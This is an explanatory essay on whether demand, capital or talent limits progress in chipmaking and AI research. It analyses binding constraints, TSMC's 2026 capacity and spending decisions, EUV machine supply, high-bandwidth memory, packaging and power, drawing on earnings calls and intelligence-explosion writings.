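# What limits progress in semiconductor hardware and in AI research: demand, capital or talent

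## What does it mean to say that demand, capital or talent limits progress?

Companies train and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems, such as chatbots and coding assistants, on specialised chips. These systems have improved because chipmakers have built more and better chips and because researchers have found better ways to use those chips. People disagree about what keeps either kind of work from going faster. The usual candidates are demand (too few buyers), capital (too little money to invest) and talent (too few people with the necessary skills). Physical inputs are a fourth, because a chip factory or a power plant takes years to build even if a company already has the money.

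Policy depends on which of the three limits progress. Training chip engineers achieves little if the factories lack customers, and subsidizing factories achieves little if nobody can staff them. Forecasts depend on it even more. Asterisk's *How Hardware Affects AI Progress*, an article written when GPT-4 was OpenAI's newest model, estimated how much the compute (the amount of calculation) behind the largest AI models could grow by 2030. It would grow by a factor of 631 if the trend of the preceding years continued, by 128 if processor speed was the limit, and by 3 if the limit was memory bandwidth, the rate at which data reaches the processor. With memory as the limit, the article expected something like GPT-5 in 2040. OpenAI released a model of that name in August 2025, though the name doesn't show how much compute it used. The article's figures are old, but the gap between 3 and 128 came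 from assuming a different input was scarce.

### More chips, better chips, better algorithms

"Progress in chips" can mean that factories make more chips a year, for example by adding a second production line for an existing design. It can also mean that engineers design chips that do more calculation for the same money, for example by using a new process node (a generation of manufacturing technology, named in nanometres). These two kinds of progress need different inputs, so an argument about what limits one may not apply to the other.

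Falling prices are an ambiguous sign of hardware progress, because compute can keep getting cheaper after chip research has slowed down. *Transformative AI and Compute*, a series of posts on the Effective Altruism Forum, separates hardware that gets better (more speed at the same price) from hardware that gets cheaper (the same speed at a lower price). It applies this distinction to a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, which modelled when companies could afford to train a transformative AI. Cotra sketched how a dollar might buy about 144 times as much calculation after twenty years. Smaller transistors would contribute a factor of 3 and chips tailored to AI a factor of 6, so better chips would account for a factor of 18. The remaining factor of 8 would come from cheaper chips, partly through mass production and partly because a design that stays current for longer spreads its development cost over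 more sales.

AI progress divides in a similar way, into more compute and better algorithms. Algorithmic efficiency is the usual measure of the latter: how little training compute it takes to reach a fixed level of capability. On ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, the compute needed for the same result halved every 16 months, according to a measurement by Hernandez and Brown that *Transformative AI and Compute* cites. The series then multiplies three quantities to get the effective compute available for a training run in a given year:

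effective compute = money spent × calculations per dollar × algorithmic efficiency

It is uncertain how much of recent AI progress came from more compute and how much from better software. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* assumes for its model that half came from each, counting data and training techniques as software along with algorithms. The model treats better software as the product of two inputs, the mental work of designing algorithms and the compute for testing them. Chips therefore contribute to AI progress through both training and research.

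### From a design to a working chip

Engineers at a company such as Nvidia first design an AI chip and test the design in software. Developing a chip can cost more than $100 million and take two years, according to the Stanford Emerging Technology Review.

The design then goes to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for other firms. The largest is TSMC, in Taiwan. Inside its fabs (chip factories), machines build circuits on discs of silicon called wafers. In the central step, lithography, ultraviolet light shines through a patterned mask onto a light-sensitive coating. Chemicals then remove part of the material, leaving one layer of the circuit. The process repeats for each layer. Light cannot print features much smaller than its own wavelength, so the finest layers need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, from machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes.

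Without fast memory, an AI processor would spend much of its time waiting for data. Memory manufacturers supply high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and send it data through many parallel connections. HBM costs far more per gigabyte than ordinary memory. According to Asterisk, heat is the main obstacle to stacking more layers. Advanced packaging joins the processor and memory into one unit; TSMC's main version for AI chips is called CoWoS. The finished units go into servers in data centres, which need cooling, network equipment and a great deal of electricity.

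### Binding constraints and elasticities

Suppose plants deliver 100 processors, 80 memory stacks and 120 packages in one month, and a finished unit takes one of each. The memory stacks run out after 80 units, leaving 20 processors and 40 packages unused. Buying 50 more processors would not increase output, but one more memory stack would allow an 81st unit. Real AI processors carry several memory stacks, which changes the numbers, but the same reasoning applies.

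Memory is the *binding constraint* here, meaning that more memory would raise output now, while more of the other inputs would add little. With enough extra memory, another input becomes the constraint. The company finishes 100 units with 25 per cent more memory, and still only 100 with 50 per cent more, because it runs out of processors.

The term became common largely through development economics. Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco (2005) wrote *Growth Diagnostics* to help governments of poor countries choose which reforms to make first. In their model, each distortion in the economy has a λ, the direct gain in welfare from easing it slightly. They recommend starting with the distortion that has the largest λ, which may not be the largest distortion. For example, abolishing a very heavy tax on foreign borrowing may have a "minuscule" effect on growth if businesses see nothing worth investing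 in. Similarly, in the chip industry, cheap loans for new fabs achieve little when no manufacturer expects to sell the chips.

Most real cases are less clear-cut than the assembly line, so economists measure how much each input limits output. The *elasticity* of output with respect to an input is the percentage by which output changes when that input changes by one per cent and the others stay fixed. In the assembly-line example, the elasticity is 1 for memory and 0 for processors. For research, the elasticities probably lie between 0 and 1. If the elasticity of progress with respect to researchers were 0.4, 10 per cent more researchers would produce about 4 per cent more progress.

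The *elasticity of substitution* is a different number, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If it is below 1, the inputs are complements, so plenty of one cannot make up for a lack of the other, and if it is above 1, they are substitutes. Processor and memory in the example have an elasticity of substitution of zero, because no quantity of processors can replace a missing memory stack. Researchers and compute are harder to classify. A careful researcher can rule out some experiments by thinking, and a laboratory with spare compute can try a hundred variants without a good theory of which will work. How far either can replace the other is an important empirical question.

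### How to recognise a limit, and how to get it wrong

Finding the binding constraint is harder than defining it. Development banks have applied Hausmann and colleagues' method for years, but Mercer-Blackman complains in *Constraints to growth* that it seldom yields priorities in practice. The reason given is that an analyst can make almost any factor look like a major constraint in some context. The same risk exists for chips and AI, where every supplier has an interest in describing its own input as the crucial one.

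Months-long queues and rationing, as in TSMC's present shortage, are the clearest sign that something other than demand is limiting current output. But order books overstate demand, because a customer who expects to get half of what it orders has reason to order double. The surplus orders disappear once supply loosens. A queue also doesn't show which input is short. Customers who queue for AI processors may be waiting for memory.

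Prices are better evidence of which input is limiting progress. In the example, the company with spare processors would pay almost the full price of a finished unit for an 81st memory stack, so memory should become expensive while processors do not. Long-term contracts can hide this for a year or more. The same logic applies to salaries, which are even easier to misread. When two laboratories bid for one famous researcher, the salary reflects what her move is worth to the winner, including the harm to its rival. It does not measure how much faster the whole field would progress with a thousand more researchers.

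Idle capacity, by contrast, suggests that an input is not the limit. Yudkowsky (2013) applies this reasoning to science as a whole in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. Astronomers and particle physicists schedule every minute on their instruments, which suggests that the instruments limit them. Most other laboratories close at night so that the staff can sleep, and he concludes that researchers' thinking time is the limit there. A microscope that stands unused for twelve hours is not the scarce input, but this does not establish that thinking time is. A laboratory that cannot afford a night shift looks the same from outside as one that cannot find the people to staff it.

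A data centre can also be fully booked while much of its processing power sits idle. According to Asterisk, processors spend at best 30 to 75 per cent of a training run calculating, and much of the remaining time goes on moving data. Adding more processors would be a poor remedy for this idleness.

The best evidence comes from a sudden change in one input, such as a new visa rule that lets in thousands of engineers or an export ban that cuts off a machine. If output changes and nothing else has changed, the input mattered. Usually something else has changed. Effects may also take years to appear, and the measure of output may be a bad one. The number of scientific papers published worldwide doubles about every 27 years, yet Yudkowsky doubts that the world changed more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970. Counting papers may therefore overstate how much extra scientists contribute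 to progress.

Each sign can mislead, so it makes sense to look for several that agree. *Diagnosing Human Capital as a Binding Constraint to Growth*, by Santos and Hani, uses this approach for skills, with four separate principles and a mix of statistical tests and simpler descriptive figures.

### Why the limits are hard to keep apart

Demand, capital and talent affect one another. Money buys engineers and machines, but only with a delay, because universities need years to train an engineer and a supplier with a full order book cannot deliver sooner just because a customer has more money. The number of skilled people may be fixed over six months, but over fifteen years it depends largely on what employers have been willing to pay. Saying that talent limits chipmaking therefore means little unless the period is specified.

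Expected demand determines whether anyone invests. Yudkowsky describes a scenario in which faster chips stop being much more useful than the previous ones, so Intel, then the leading chipmaker, has too little incentive to build new factories. Chips stop improving, and an observer might blame a shortage of capital or ideas, although the cause is weak demand. A talent shortage can similarly look like a lack of interest among investors. Hausmann and colleagues begin by asking whether investment is low because returns are low or because finance is hard to get, and where returns are low they look for missing complements such as skilled workers.

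Limits also move, because investment flows to the scarcest input until another becomes scarcer. *Semiconductor Supply Chain Bottlenecks*, a set of unsigned notes on an interview with the analyst Dylan Patel, places the tightest bottleneck for AI chips at packaging in 2023, at power and data centres in 2024 and 2025, and at wafers and memory from 2026. The notes are second-hand and don't prove the dates, but the pattern is what we would expect from the assembly example.

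### Where the question comes from

People began to ask this about AI while debating the "intelligence explosion", the idea that machines able to do AI research would build better machines, which would in turn build even better ones. In *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, Shulman and Sandberg (2010) discussed several AI researchers' argument that hardware would improve until computing power beyond that of a human brain was cheap, that programmers would then need perhaps two decades to write software of human ability, and that human-level AI would therefore arrive before 2060.

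The weak step is from hardware to software. In *Why early singularities are softer*, a summary of a talk, Sandberg (2010) notes that hardware capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970 and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, but machine intelligence had not improved as radically. He argues that this is because AI needs a series of rare inventions, each of which has to wait for the results of earlier experiments. On this view, 10,000 people working for one year would probably achieve less than 1,000 working for ten.

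Whether hardware or software limits progress affects what happens after the first human-level AI is built. If hardware is the limit, that AI will use nearly all the computing power its makers can afford, and further growth will have to wait for more chips. If software is the limit, hardware will already be plentiful when the last insight arrives, so the makers can run many copies at once. Sandberg therefore expects an early breakthrough to lead to gradual change and a late one to abrupt change.

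The software view was apparently common at the time; Salamon (2011) wrote that most AI researchers suspected software was the bottleneck. Some of the evidence for it is now dated. In 2020 OpenAI found that performance improves regularly with compute, and companies have since spent heavily because of this finding. Asterisk summarises the relation as about 11 per cent less error for ten times the compute. Sandberg treated the matter as open. IEET's *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* quotes him listing economic growth, investment, experiments, software and hardware as possible limits, and asking which limits progress most and "how can this be ascertained".

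Yudkowsky argues that Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, results from the work of engineers, so engineers who thought faster would speed it up. He doesn't think hiring more engineers would have the same effect. Intel could have hired twice as many researchers but did not, and he infers that its discoveries have to come one after another. That inference seems too quick, because a company stops hiring when the next researcher would cost more than she brings in, and this can also happen because customers will not pay for new chips twice as often. In his footnotes, Yudkowsky offers two further explanations: Intel may have paced its research to match what the industry expected, or waited for discoveries made elsewhere.

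He and Sandberg also show that "talent" is an ambiguous word. A field may depend entirely on clever people and still gain little from having more of them, if it lacks time for one idea to build on another. The word is still ambiguous in the current debate. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers AI systems that do the research themselves, and expects software gains to come especially fast because physical manufacturing does not slow them down.

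The common view that demand and capital limit chips while talent limits AI research looks doubtful in 2026, at least for chips. If these were the binding constraints, more orders and more money would raise chip output while more engineers would add little, and an AI laboratory would gain more from additional skilled researchers than from additional compute. But customers are already queuing at TSMC, which suggests that demand is not what limits chip output. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review also reports a significant talent shortage in the American chip industry, particularly in hardware design and manufacturing, and projects that cuts in public funding will reduce the number of new graduates just as companies need more of them. A shortage in one country does not prove that talent limits the world's output of chips, since most advanced chips are made in Taiwan, but it does cast doubt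 on the division between the two fields.

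## Is chip production held back by a lack of demand?

Weak demand can limit chip output in two ways. When present demand is low, customers order less than existing fabs can make, so machines stand idle and more orders would raise output at once. Low expected demand limits output later, because a company that doubts it will find buyers in 2029 doesn't build a fab in 2026, and may then have more orders in 2029 than it can fill. Present demand is clearly not what limits advanced chips in late 2026. Whether expected demand limits them is harder to judge, because TSMC has to estimate demand years ahead and pays for the empty fab if its estimate is too high.

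### Orders exceed what TSMC can make

On 4 June, after TSMC's annual meeting, its chief executive C.C. Wei told reporters that customers wanted more than the company could supply. Wang (2026), in *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*, quotes him calling this year's growth "insane". Six weeks later, during the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), an analyst said that he and his colleagues assumed demand for 3-nanometre and newer chips exceeded supply by 30 to 50 per cent, and asked whether the gap was even larger. Wei would not give a number but called the gap very big.

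TSMC's autumn figures also suggest that demand was strong. Third-quarter revenue was $46.7 billion, 41 per cent more than a year earlier, according to 聯合新聞網's *整理包／「掌握每一個機會」產業景氣風向球 台積電法說會八大重點一次看* (2026), a Taiwanese summary of the October earnings call. On that call Wei raised his 2026 sales growth forecast from slightly above 40 per cent to 44 per cent, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). October sales, in Taiwan dollars, were 59.7 per cent higher than a year earlier, according to company figures in The Tribune's *TSMC October revenue surges 59.7% YoY to USD 17.61 billion* (2026). On 23 November TSMC responded to public doubts about the AI boom by saying that advanced capacity still fell short of demand, in a statement printed in NOWnews' *AI市場雜音不斷！台積電信心喊話* (2026).

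Most of this evidence comes from the seller, and fast-growing revenue would also fit a company that was just keeping up with its orders. TSMC's behaviour is more convincing. It normally stops adding capacity at a process node once it has reached its target there. But according to the transcript in *台积电法说会* (张, 2026), a Chinese report on the October call, Wei announced one more fab for 3-nanometre chips on top of three already planned, although these chips are no longer TSMC's newest. TSMC is also converting 5-nanometre machines to 3-nanometre work. In July, Wei welcomed a rival packaging technology from Intel because TSMC's own packaging lines were so full that they limited his customers' growth.

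Buyers describe the same shortage. In Stratechery's *TSMC Risk*, the analyst Ben Thompson quotes executives of Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta who told investors that demand for their computing capacity exceeded supply. They too have an interest in saying so, since they need to justify enormous spending.

The shortage doesn't extend to all chips. Many products still use mature nodes, manufacturing technology that is many years old. In July Wei said that the only mature-node chips in short supply were those connected with AI, chiefly the ones that manage electrical power in data centres, and some sensors. Consumer demand was weak, partly because components had become expensive. A factory making ordinary chips for household electronics may therefore lack customers.

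Some of TSMC's competitors also lack customers, even for advanced chips. Thompson calls this the main problem of Intel and Samsung as foundries. A chip designer needs years to get a design working on another company's process, and loses those years if the process performs poorly. Most therefore stay with TSMC and wait for capacity. So a lack of demand can keep Intel from building even when TSMC can't make enough chips for its customers.

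The apparent gap between demand and supply also depends on price. Wei told analysts that he would not suddenly charge four or five times as much, because his customers had to survive, although he was jealous of a memory company with a gross margin of 86 per cent. (Gross margin is the share of revenue left after production costs; TSMC's was 67.7 per cent in that quarter.) A much higher price would shorten the queue even if TSMC made no more wafers, and it would also make new fabs more attractive to build.

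### What TSMC plans to spend

In January TSMC planned capital expenditure of $52–56 billion for 2026, and in July it raised the range to $60–64 billion. In October it kept that range, even though it had just raised its sales forecast, and Wei described the company's planning for 2027 as prudent. TSMC seems not fully convinced that the boom will last.

The October transcript mostly removes that impression. Wei spoke of prudence directly after describing the trouble in consumer and price-sensitive markets, a connection he had also made in July. He then said demand for advanced nodes remained extremely strong. The 2026 budget was also not much of a guide to 2027, because only eleven weeks of the year were left. Chief financial officer Wendell Huang said only that spending from 2026 to 2028 would be significantly higher than in the previous three years. Analysts expect a large increase. For 2027,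 张 cites forecasts of $85 billion from Goldman Sachs and $90 billion from UBS, and an average of $75 billion in a Bloomberg survey.

TSMC plans cautiously. It asks its customers, and the cloud companies they sell to, how much they will need. Wei believes that each gives him an honest number, but in July he told analysts that "all the truth together is not a truth". Every chief executive plans to win, and they cannot all win at once, so TSMC reduces the total. It also sends teams to American data centres to check on construction and power supply, because it doesn't want its chips to end up in a warehouse.

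TSMC has also left itself room to change its plans. In July it announced another $100 billion for Arizona, which brought the total there to $265 billion. When two analysts asked for a timetable, Wei gave none because the schedule would depend on the market, so the sum is better read as a plan than as a commitment. The money TSMC does spend also buys less than it used to. Wei named higher machine prices as the second reason for July's increase, after demand.

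### Why a foundry builds less than its customers want

An example with invented numbers shows why a foundry may reasonably hold back from building capacity. Suppose a unit of capacity costs the foundry 1 and earns it 1.5 if a customer uses it, but nothing otherwise. Building is then profitable on average only if the chance of use is above 1 ÷ 1.5, or 67 per cent.

The same unit is worth 5 to the customer, which has to turn business away without it. If the customer had to pay for the construction itself, it would want the unit built whenever the chance of needing it was above 1 ÷ 5, or 20 per cent. Even if both agree that the chance is 50 per cent, the foundry expects to lose 0.25 and refuses to build, while the customer sees an expected value of 2.5 for something that costs 1 and thinks the foundry is far too timid.

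Each additional fab is also less likely to fill up, though the first almost certainly will. Suppose demand in 2029 is equally likely to be anything between 100 and 200 units. The foundry stops building at 133 units, because the chance that the next unit will be needed has by then dropped to 67 per cent. Customers would like it to build 180. On these numbers, sensible planning leads to a queue two times out of three, so a queue doesn't prove that anybody made a mistake.

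TSMC earns much more than the foundry in the example. Its gross margin was 66.4 per cent in the third quarter, so production costs took about a third of revenue. Judged by that margin alone, building would make sense even when the odds are fairly poor. The real threshold is probably higher, though it is hard to estimate from outside. The margin is an average over old and new fabs, and fabs abroad and new nodes earn less at first. It also leaves out research and the cost of capital. In addition, customers can use idle capacity to bargain down the price of every other wafer.

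Prices also affect whether a foundry builds. If the foundry in the example charged 3 instead of 1.5, it would build at any chance above 33 per cent. By keeping prices moderate, Wei leaves more of each chip's value with his customers but gives TSMC less reason to take risks for them.

### What earlier gluts taught chipmakers

Chipmakers have good reason to worry that demand will fall short of capacity. World chip sales fell by about a third in 2001, after the dot-com boom. Memory makers are especially exposed, because one company's standard memory chips can replace another's. When prices are high, they all expand, the new fabs open at roughly the same time, and prices collapse.

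This happened again after the pandemic, when people bought fewer computers and phones. Revenue at Micron, an American memory maker, fell from $30.8 billion in its 2022 financial year to $15.5 billion in the next, when it made a net loss of $5.8 billion. SK Hynix of South Korea, a leading supplier of high-bandwidth memory, made an operating loss of 7.7 trillion won (about $6 billion) in 2023. Three years later, Wei envied a memory company's margins.

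TSMC stayed profitable through that slump but had to cut its spending plans. In 2021, when carmakers and electronics companies were desperate for chips, it announced it would invest $100 billion over three years. It planned to spend $40–44 billion in 2022 but cut the plan to about $36 billion that October. In 2023 its revenue fell by about 9 per cent in dollars. When an analyst asked in July 2026 for another three-year figure like the one from 2021, Huang had no number to share.

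The comparison with 2021 is imperfect because the buyers are different. Pandemic demand came from households, which would not need another laptop for years after buying one. Demand for AI chips comes from a few very large companies that rent out computing power and say they could rent out more. Because there are so few of them, TSMC can more easily check what its customers are doing, but it also depends on the decisions of fewer companies. High-performance computing, which includes AI chips, brought in 68 per cent of TSMC's third-quarter revenue.

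### Prepayments and guarantees

Customers who want more capacity can take on part of the risk. In the invented example, suppose the chance of use is again 50 per cent and the customer pays a deposit of 0.5. The deposit counts towards the price if the customer uses the capacity, and the foundry keeps it otherwise. The foundry now receives 1.5 in half the cases and 0.5 in the other half. The average is 1, so the foundry breaks even, and any larger deposit makes the unit worth building.

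A purchase guarantee shifts all the risk to the customer, which promises to pay 1.5 whether or not it needs the unit. The foundry then makes a certain profit of 0.5. The customer should sign if the chance of use exceeds 1.5 ÷ 5, or 30 per cent, up from the original 20 per cent because the customer now pays the foundry's profit as well as the cost of construction.

A customer's guarantee protects a foundry only if the customer can still pay in a slump. An AI start-up with no other business would cancel its orders in a slump, and might then lack the money to honour its guarantee. A foundry should therefore prefer cash in advance, or a guarantee from a company with other sources of income.

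Companies do commit to future purchases. In its report for the quarter that ended in October 2025, Nvidia listed about $50 billion of obligations to its suppliers for components and manufacturing capacity. These commitments mainly secure near-term deliveries, so they do less to support investment in a fab that will open in 2028. Samsung signed a longer contract in July 2025, agreeing to make about $16.5 billion worth of chips for Tesla by the end of 2033, many of them at a Texas factory that it had been slow to finish while it lacked customers. The order gave Samsung a reason to finish the factory, which a shortage elsewhere in the industry had not done.

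Elon Musk plans a large chip factory called Terafab, and Wei said in October 2026 that the two sides were discussing whether TSMC could use its capacity. He left open who would own the plant, but insisted that TSMC would have to operate it. If Musk's side paid for the building, TSMC would gain capacity without bearing the full cost if the fab sat empty. TSMC has shown no interest in taking on more of its customers' risk. When an analyst asked in July whether it might help finance the companies that use its chips, as some of its customers do, Wei said no.

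### Is TSMC the brake on AI?

Thompson's essay makes the strongest case that TSMC's caution is slowing AI down. TSMC's capital expenditure jumped in 2021, then stayed roughly flat, falling slightly in both 2023 and 2024. The cloud companies responded to the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 with a huge increase in spending, but TSMC did not follow until 2025, when it raised its spending by 37 per cent to $41 billion. Since a fab takes two to three years to build, Thompson blames the present shortage on those flat years. He expected another shortage to result from TSMC's planned spending for 2026, which was then still $52–56 billion and growing more slowly than the cloud companies' spending.

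He objects to who bears the risk, but he doesn't accuse TSMC of irrationality, because nearly all of a foundry's costs are capital expenditure and don't fall when orders do. If TSMC builds too little, the cloud companies lose revenue they could have earned, possibly hundreds of billions of dollars. This loss is easy to overlook because nobody goes bankrupt from it. Similarly, in the example above, the loss of 1 falls on the foundry and the loss of 5 on its customer.

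His history is open to doubt, though. The flat years coincided with the slump, when TSMC's revenue fell, and weak orders for phone and computer chips gave it reasons to postpone fabs whatever it thought of ChatGPT. Extra wafers also might not have helped much at first. If Dylan Patel's dates for the tightest bottlenecks are right, wafers from additional fabs would have had to wait for packaging in 2023, and finished chips would have had to wait for electricity in 2024 and 2025. TSMC would still be partly to blame, because it runs the packaging lines too.

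By January 2026 the cloud companies were telling Wei that TSMC's silicon was the bottleneck and that he should not worry about power. However, 聯合新聞網's *台積電喊先進製程需求「永無止境」 AI成長呈現拋物線攀升* (2026) reports that his colleague Kevin Zhang, speaking in Tokyo on 11 November, described power as a bottleneck for customers, along with substrates, the small boards on which packaged chips sit. Zhang also said that demand for advanced nodes was never-ending.

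Wei's defence is that demand might not last. In January he said he was "very nervous" about whether it was real, and that careless investment would be "a big disaster to TSMC". Money spent in 2026 adds almost nothing to output that year and only a little in 2027, so his decision depends on demand in 2028 and 2029. He expects demand to be very strong until about 2030, but told analysts in July that he was not sure whether it would dip before then. It could dip if investors lost patience with companies that spend more than they earn, or if AI companies slowed their own development for safety. Slower development would not necessarily leave fabs idle, because existing AI systems also need chips to serve their users, but it would make the forecasts behind TSMC's plans less reliable.

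A temporary drop in demand would hurt TSMC less than the hypothetical example implies, because the example assumes that an unused unit never earns anything. A fab that is half empty in 2028 can fill up in 2030, and TSMC can move some production between its 7-, 5- and 3-nanometre lines. The strongest reason for caution is the risk of a long collapse in demand, which is also the hardest risk to estimate.

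TSMC has become less cautious since Thompson wrote his essay. By April he thought the company's tone had changed from sceptical to convinced, according to the notes in Ray Data Co's *TSMC Earnings, New N3 Fabs, The Nvidia Ramp* (2026). The midpoint of TSMC's current budget, $62 billion, is about 51 per cent more than it spent in 2025, whereas the January plan implied a 32 per cent increase. Higher machine prices account for some of the difference.

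Thompson argues that pleading with TSMC is useless, since the cloud companies would be asking it to take on a risk it has already declined. He wants them to order from Intel and Samsung, so that TSMC fears losing business. In the example, if turning a customer away also costs the foundry 1 in later orders, building is worthwhile when the chance of demand is above 40 per cent, rather than 67. Intel and Samsung would also add fabs.

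There are signs that TSMC fears losing business to other foundries. On a call in October, Wei said that he had no intention of leaving business to others. But in July he had said that changing foundries is hard because it takes about five years to prepare a design and the capacity for it. Supply-chain sources cited in *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* (Chen, 2026) took the October call mainly as a display of bargaining power. TSMC loses little by letting customers wait as long as they have no other foundry to turn to.

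## If the money is there, what slows the building of chip capacity?

TSMC ordered too little capacity a few years ago because it was cautious. It has since raised its budget by half, but it must still wait until 2028 for many of the extra wafers. Part of the delay is the time it takes to build and equip a fab. The rest is because the makers of lithography machines and memory also planned cautiously and can't double their deliveries at short notice.

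### From a budget to a finished chip

As a rule of thumb, machines account for 70 to 80 percent of the cost of a new fab, and the building and its cleanroom (a hall with almost no dust in the air) account for the rest. The table gives rough durations for a fab in Taiwan that uses a process TSMC has already mastered.

| Step | Months |
|---|---|
| Site and permits | 3–6 |
| Building and cleanroom | 12–18 |
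| Delivery of machines, mostly during construction | 12–18 |
| Installing and adjusting the machines | 9–12 |
| First wafers through the fab, packaging and server assembly | 5–7 |
| Rise from first production to full output | 6–12 |

Because several of these steps overlap, volume production starts about two to two and a half years after the decision, and full output takes roughly three.

Land is rarely the problem. Taiwan's science parks provide plots with water and electricity, and Wei expects the land TSMC already owns in Arizona to last a decade, according to Financial Express. Equipping a finished fab is slow. TSMC has finished building its second Arizona fab and was moving in machines in October 2026, but it doesn't plan to start volume production until the third quarter of 2027.

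Even with every machine running, many of the first chips don't work. The *yield* is the share of chips on a wafer that do. In a simple model it is e^(−DA), where D is the number of defects per square centimetre and A is the area of the chip in square centimetres. With 0.1 defects per square centimetre and a chip of 8 square centimetres, about the size of a large AI processor, the yield is 45 per cent. Halving the defects raises it to 67 per cent, so the same machines produce about 50 per cent more working chips. Designers also reduce the losses by adding spare circuits. Engineers reduce defects by running wafers and tracing what went wrong, and more money speeds up this process only a little.

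TSMC began volume production on its 2-nanometre process in the last quarter of 2025, and the process's share of wafer revenue has risen gradually since. It was 3 per cent in the second quarter of 2026 and 8 per cent in the third, according to the company's results.

TSMC can apparently build a fab on a prepared site in less time than the durations in the table. According to the transcript in 张, the extra 3-nanometre fab in Tainan that TSMC announced in October 2026 should reach volume production in the first half of 2028, 15 to 20 months after the announcement. TSMC had probably done some of the preparation before announcing the fab, so the real interval may be longer. The second Arizona fab, which TSMC announced in December 2022, will have taken almost five years, although the company also changed the schedule to suit demand and subsidies.

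These times apply only to adding capacity for an existing process. In July Wei said it takes five to seven years to develop a new process, build capacity for it and reach high volume. His example was A14, the successor to 2 nanometres, which TSMC plans to produce in volume from 2028. Doubling the budget in 2026 can't bring A14 forward to 2027.

Reports of TSMC's October call disagree about how many plants it is building. 三立新聞網's *台積Q3法說／擴大2奈米產能 魏哲家談美、日設廠進度* (2026) gives nearly 25 fabs, as does the summary at the top of 张's article. The transcript below that summary gives nearly 20, with 13 in Taiwan and five or six abroad, as does Yicai's *台积电季度净利润创新高* (2026). The breakdown adds up to 18 or 19, so nearly 20 must be right. The total includes packaging plants and covers several years, so it is a poor guide to how many wafers TSMC will add in any one year.

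### The queue for machines

In July TSMC's chief financial officer, Wendell Huang, said he foresaw no bottlenecks to the company's expansion, because it plans with its toolmakers well in advance. By October he was describing the supply of machines as tight.

TSMC's forecasts help explain the change. At the end of 2025 the company estimated how many machines it would need over the following year. Its executive Cliff Hou told an industry fair that the requirement had risen to 1.5 times that estimate by the end of March and 1.9 times by July. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC fab equipment demand nearly doubles in six months* points out that the capex budget rose by only about 15 per cent in the meantime. Some of the extra machines may be cheap. More likely, many will arrive and appear in the budget only in 2027 or later. Either way, TSMC's spending in 2026 understates how much it is trying to buy.

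EUV machines are the hardest to get because ASML is their only maker. It shipped 44 of the standard type in 2025 and plans about 65 for 2026. ASML (2026) announced in July that it would add 30 per cent to that capacity for 2027 and was looking into another 30 per cent for 2028. That would mean about 85 machines in 2027 and 110 in 2028, according to *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). By October ASML expected even these numbers to fall short of demand, and some customers wanted to order for 2030.

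Chipmakers had received roughly 300 EUV machines by the end of 2025. Another 260 over three years would increase that stock by 87 per cent, or about 23 per cent a year. A lack of money does not limit this number. ASML earned €4.1 billion from 17 machines in the third quarter, or about €240 million each. At that price, all 110 machines planned for 2028 would cost less than half of TSMC's budget for 2026.

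ASML depends on its own suppliers. Two of them are German companies: Zeiss, which makes the mirrors that guide the light, and Trumpf, which makes the lasers that help produce it. They need new halls, measuring equipment and trained staff before ASML can assemble more machines. They also face the problem that made TSMC cautious, since a specialised mirror factory is worth little if orders stop. In July 2025 ASML warned that it could not confirm any growth in 2026, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). It now expects revenue to rise by about 36 per cent this year. A supplier that had planned for no growth would now be badly short of capacity.

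In 2025 ASML expected its most advanced customers to add about 30 per cent more EUV capacity with roughly as many new machines as in 2024, because each new one was faster, according to AllMind AI's *ASML Q2 2025 Earnings Call* (2025). The model due in early 2027 can process 260 wafers an hour, up from 230, which adds 21,600 exposures a month. If a wafer needs 20 EUV exposures, one new machine could handle about 1,000 more wafers a month than its predecessor. Chipmakers can also get more from the machines they already own by buying upgrades from ASML, which are the quickest way to turn money into output because they need no new building.

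Wei told analysts in July that testers, the machines that check finished chips, had also run short because some customers' products need more testing than before.

### Memory, packaging and power

Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make nearly all high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Memory makers can switch lines from ordinary memory to HBM fairly quickly, but Micron estimates that a gigabyte of HBM uses about three times as much wafer area, so each gigabyte they add takes about three gigabytes of ordinary memory off the market. This is one reason phones and laptops have become more expensive during the AI boom.

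In December 2025 Micron told investors that it could fill only half to two-thirds of some important customers' orders. StatementDog's *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026) summarises ASML's view that scarce memory has pushed up prices for both HBM and ordinary chips, and that its sales to memory makers should grow by more than 75 per cent this year. New memory factories take as long to build as TSMC's. Micron's factory in Idaho and SK Hynix's in Yongin should start up in 2027, and Samsung's next one in Pyeongtaek in 2028.

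Packaging is easier to expand because it needs no EUV machines and its cleanrooms are less demanding. In August 2024 TSMC bought a disused display factory in Tainan for packaging and was fitting it out the following spring. TSMC doesn't publish its CoWoS capacity, but analysts estimate that it grew from around 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to between 70,000 and 80,000 two years later. NOWnews reports that in October Wei still couldn't fully meet demand for CoWoS.

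One reason is that chip packages are growing. Engineers measure them in reticle fields, each the largest area a lithography machine can expose at once. TSMC now produces packages of 5.5 fields and plans one of 14 fields, with up to 20 memory stacks, for 2028, according to 聯合新聞網. The larger package has about two and a half times the area, so a packaging line that doubled the total area it could process by then would still make fewer packages than it does now, though each would do much more calculation.

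Electric power limits the use of chips rather than their manufacture. In late 2025 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said the company might have chips in stock that it could not plug in because it lacked finished buildings with a power supply. A new grid connection can take several years in parts of the United States, and gas turbine makers have long backlogs of orders.

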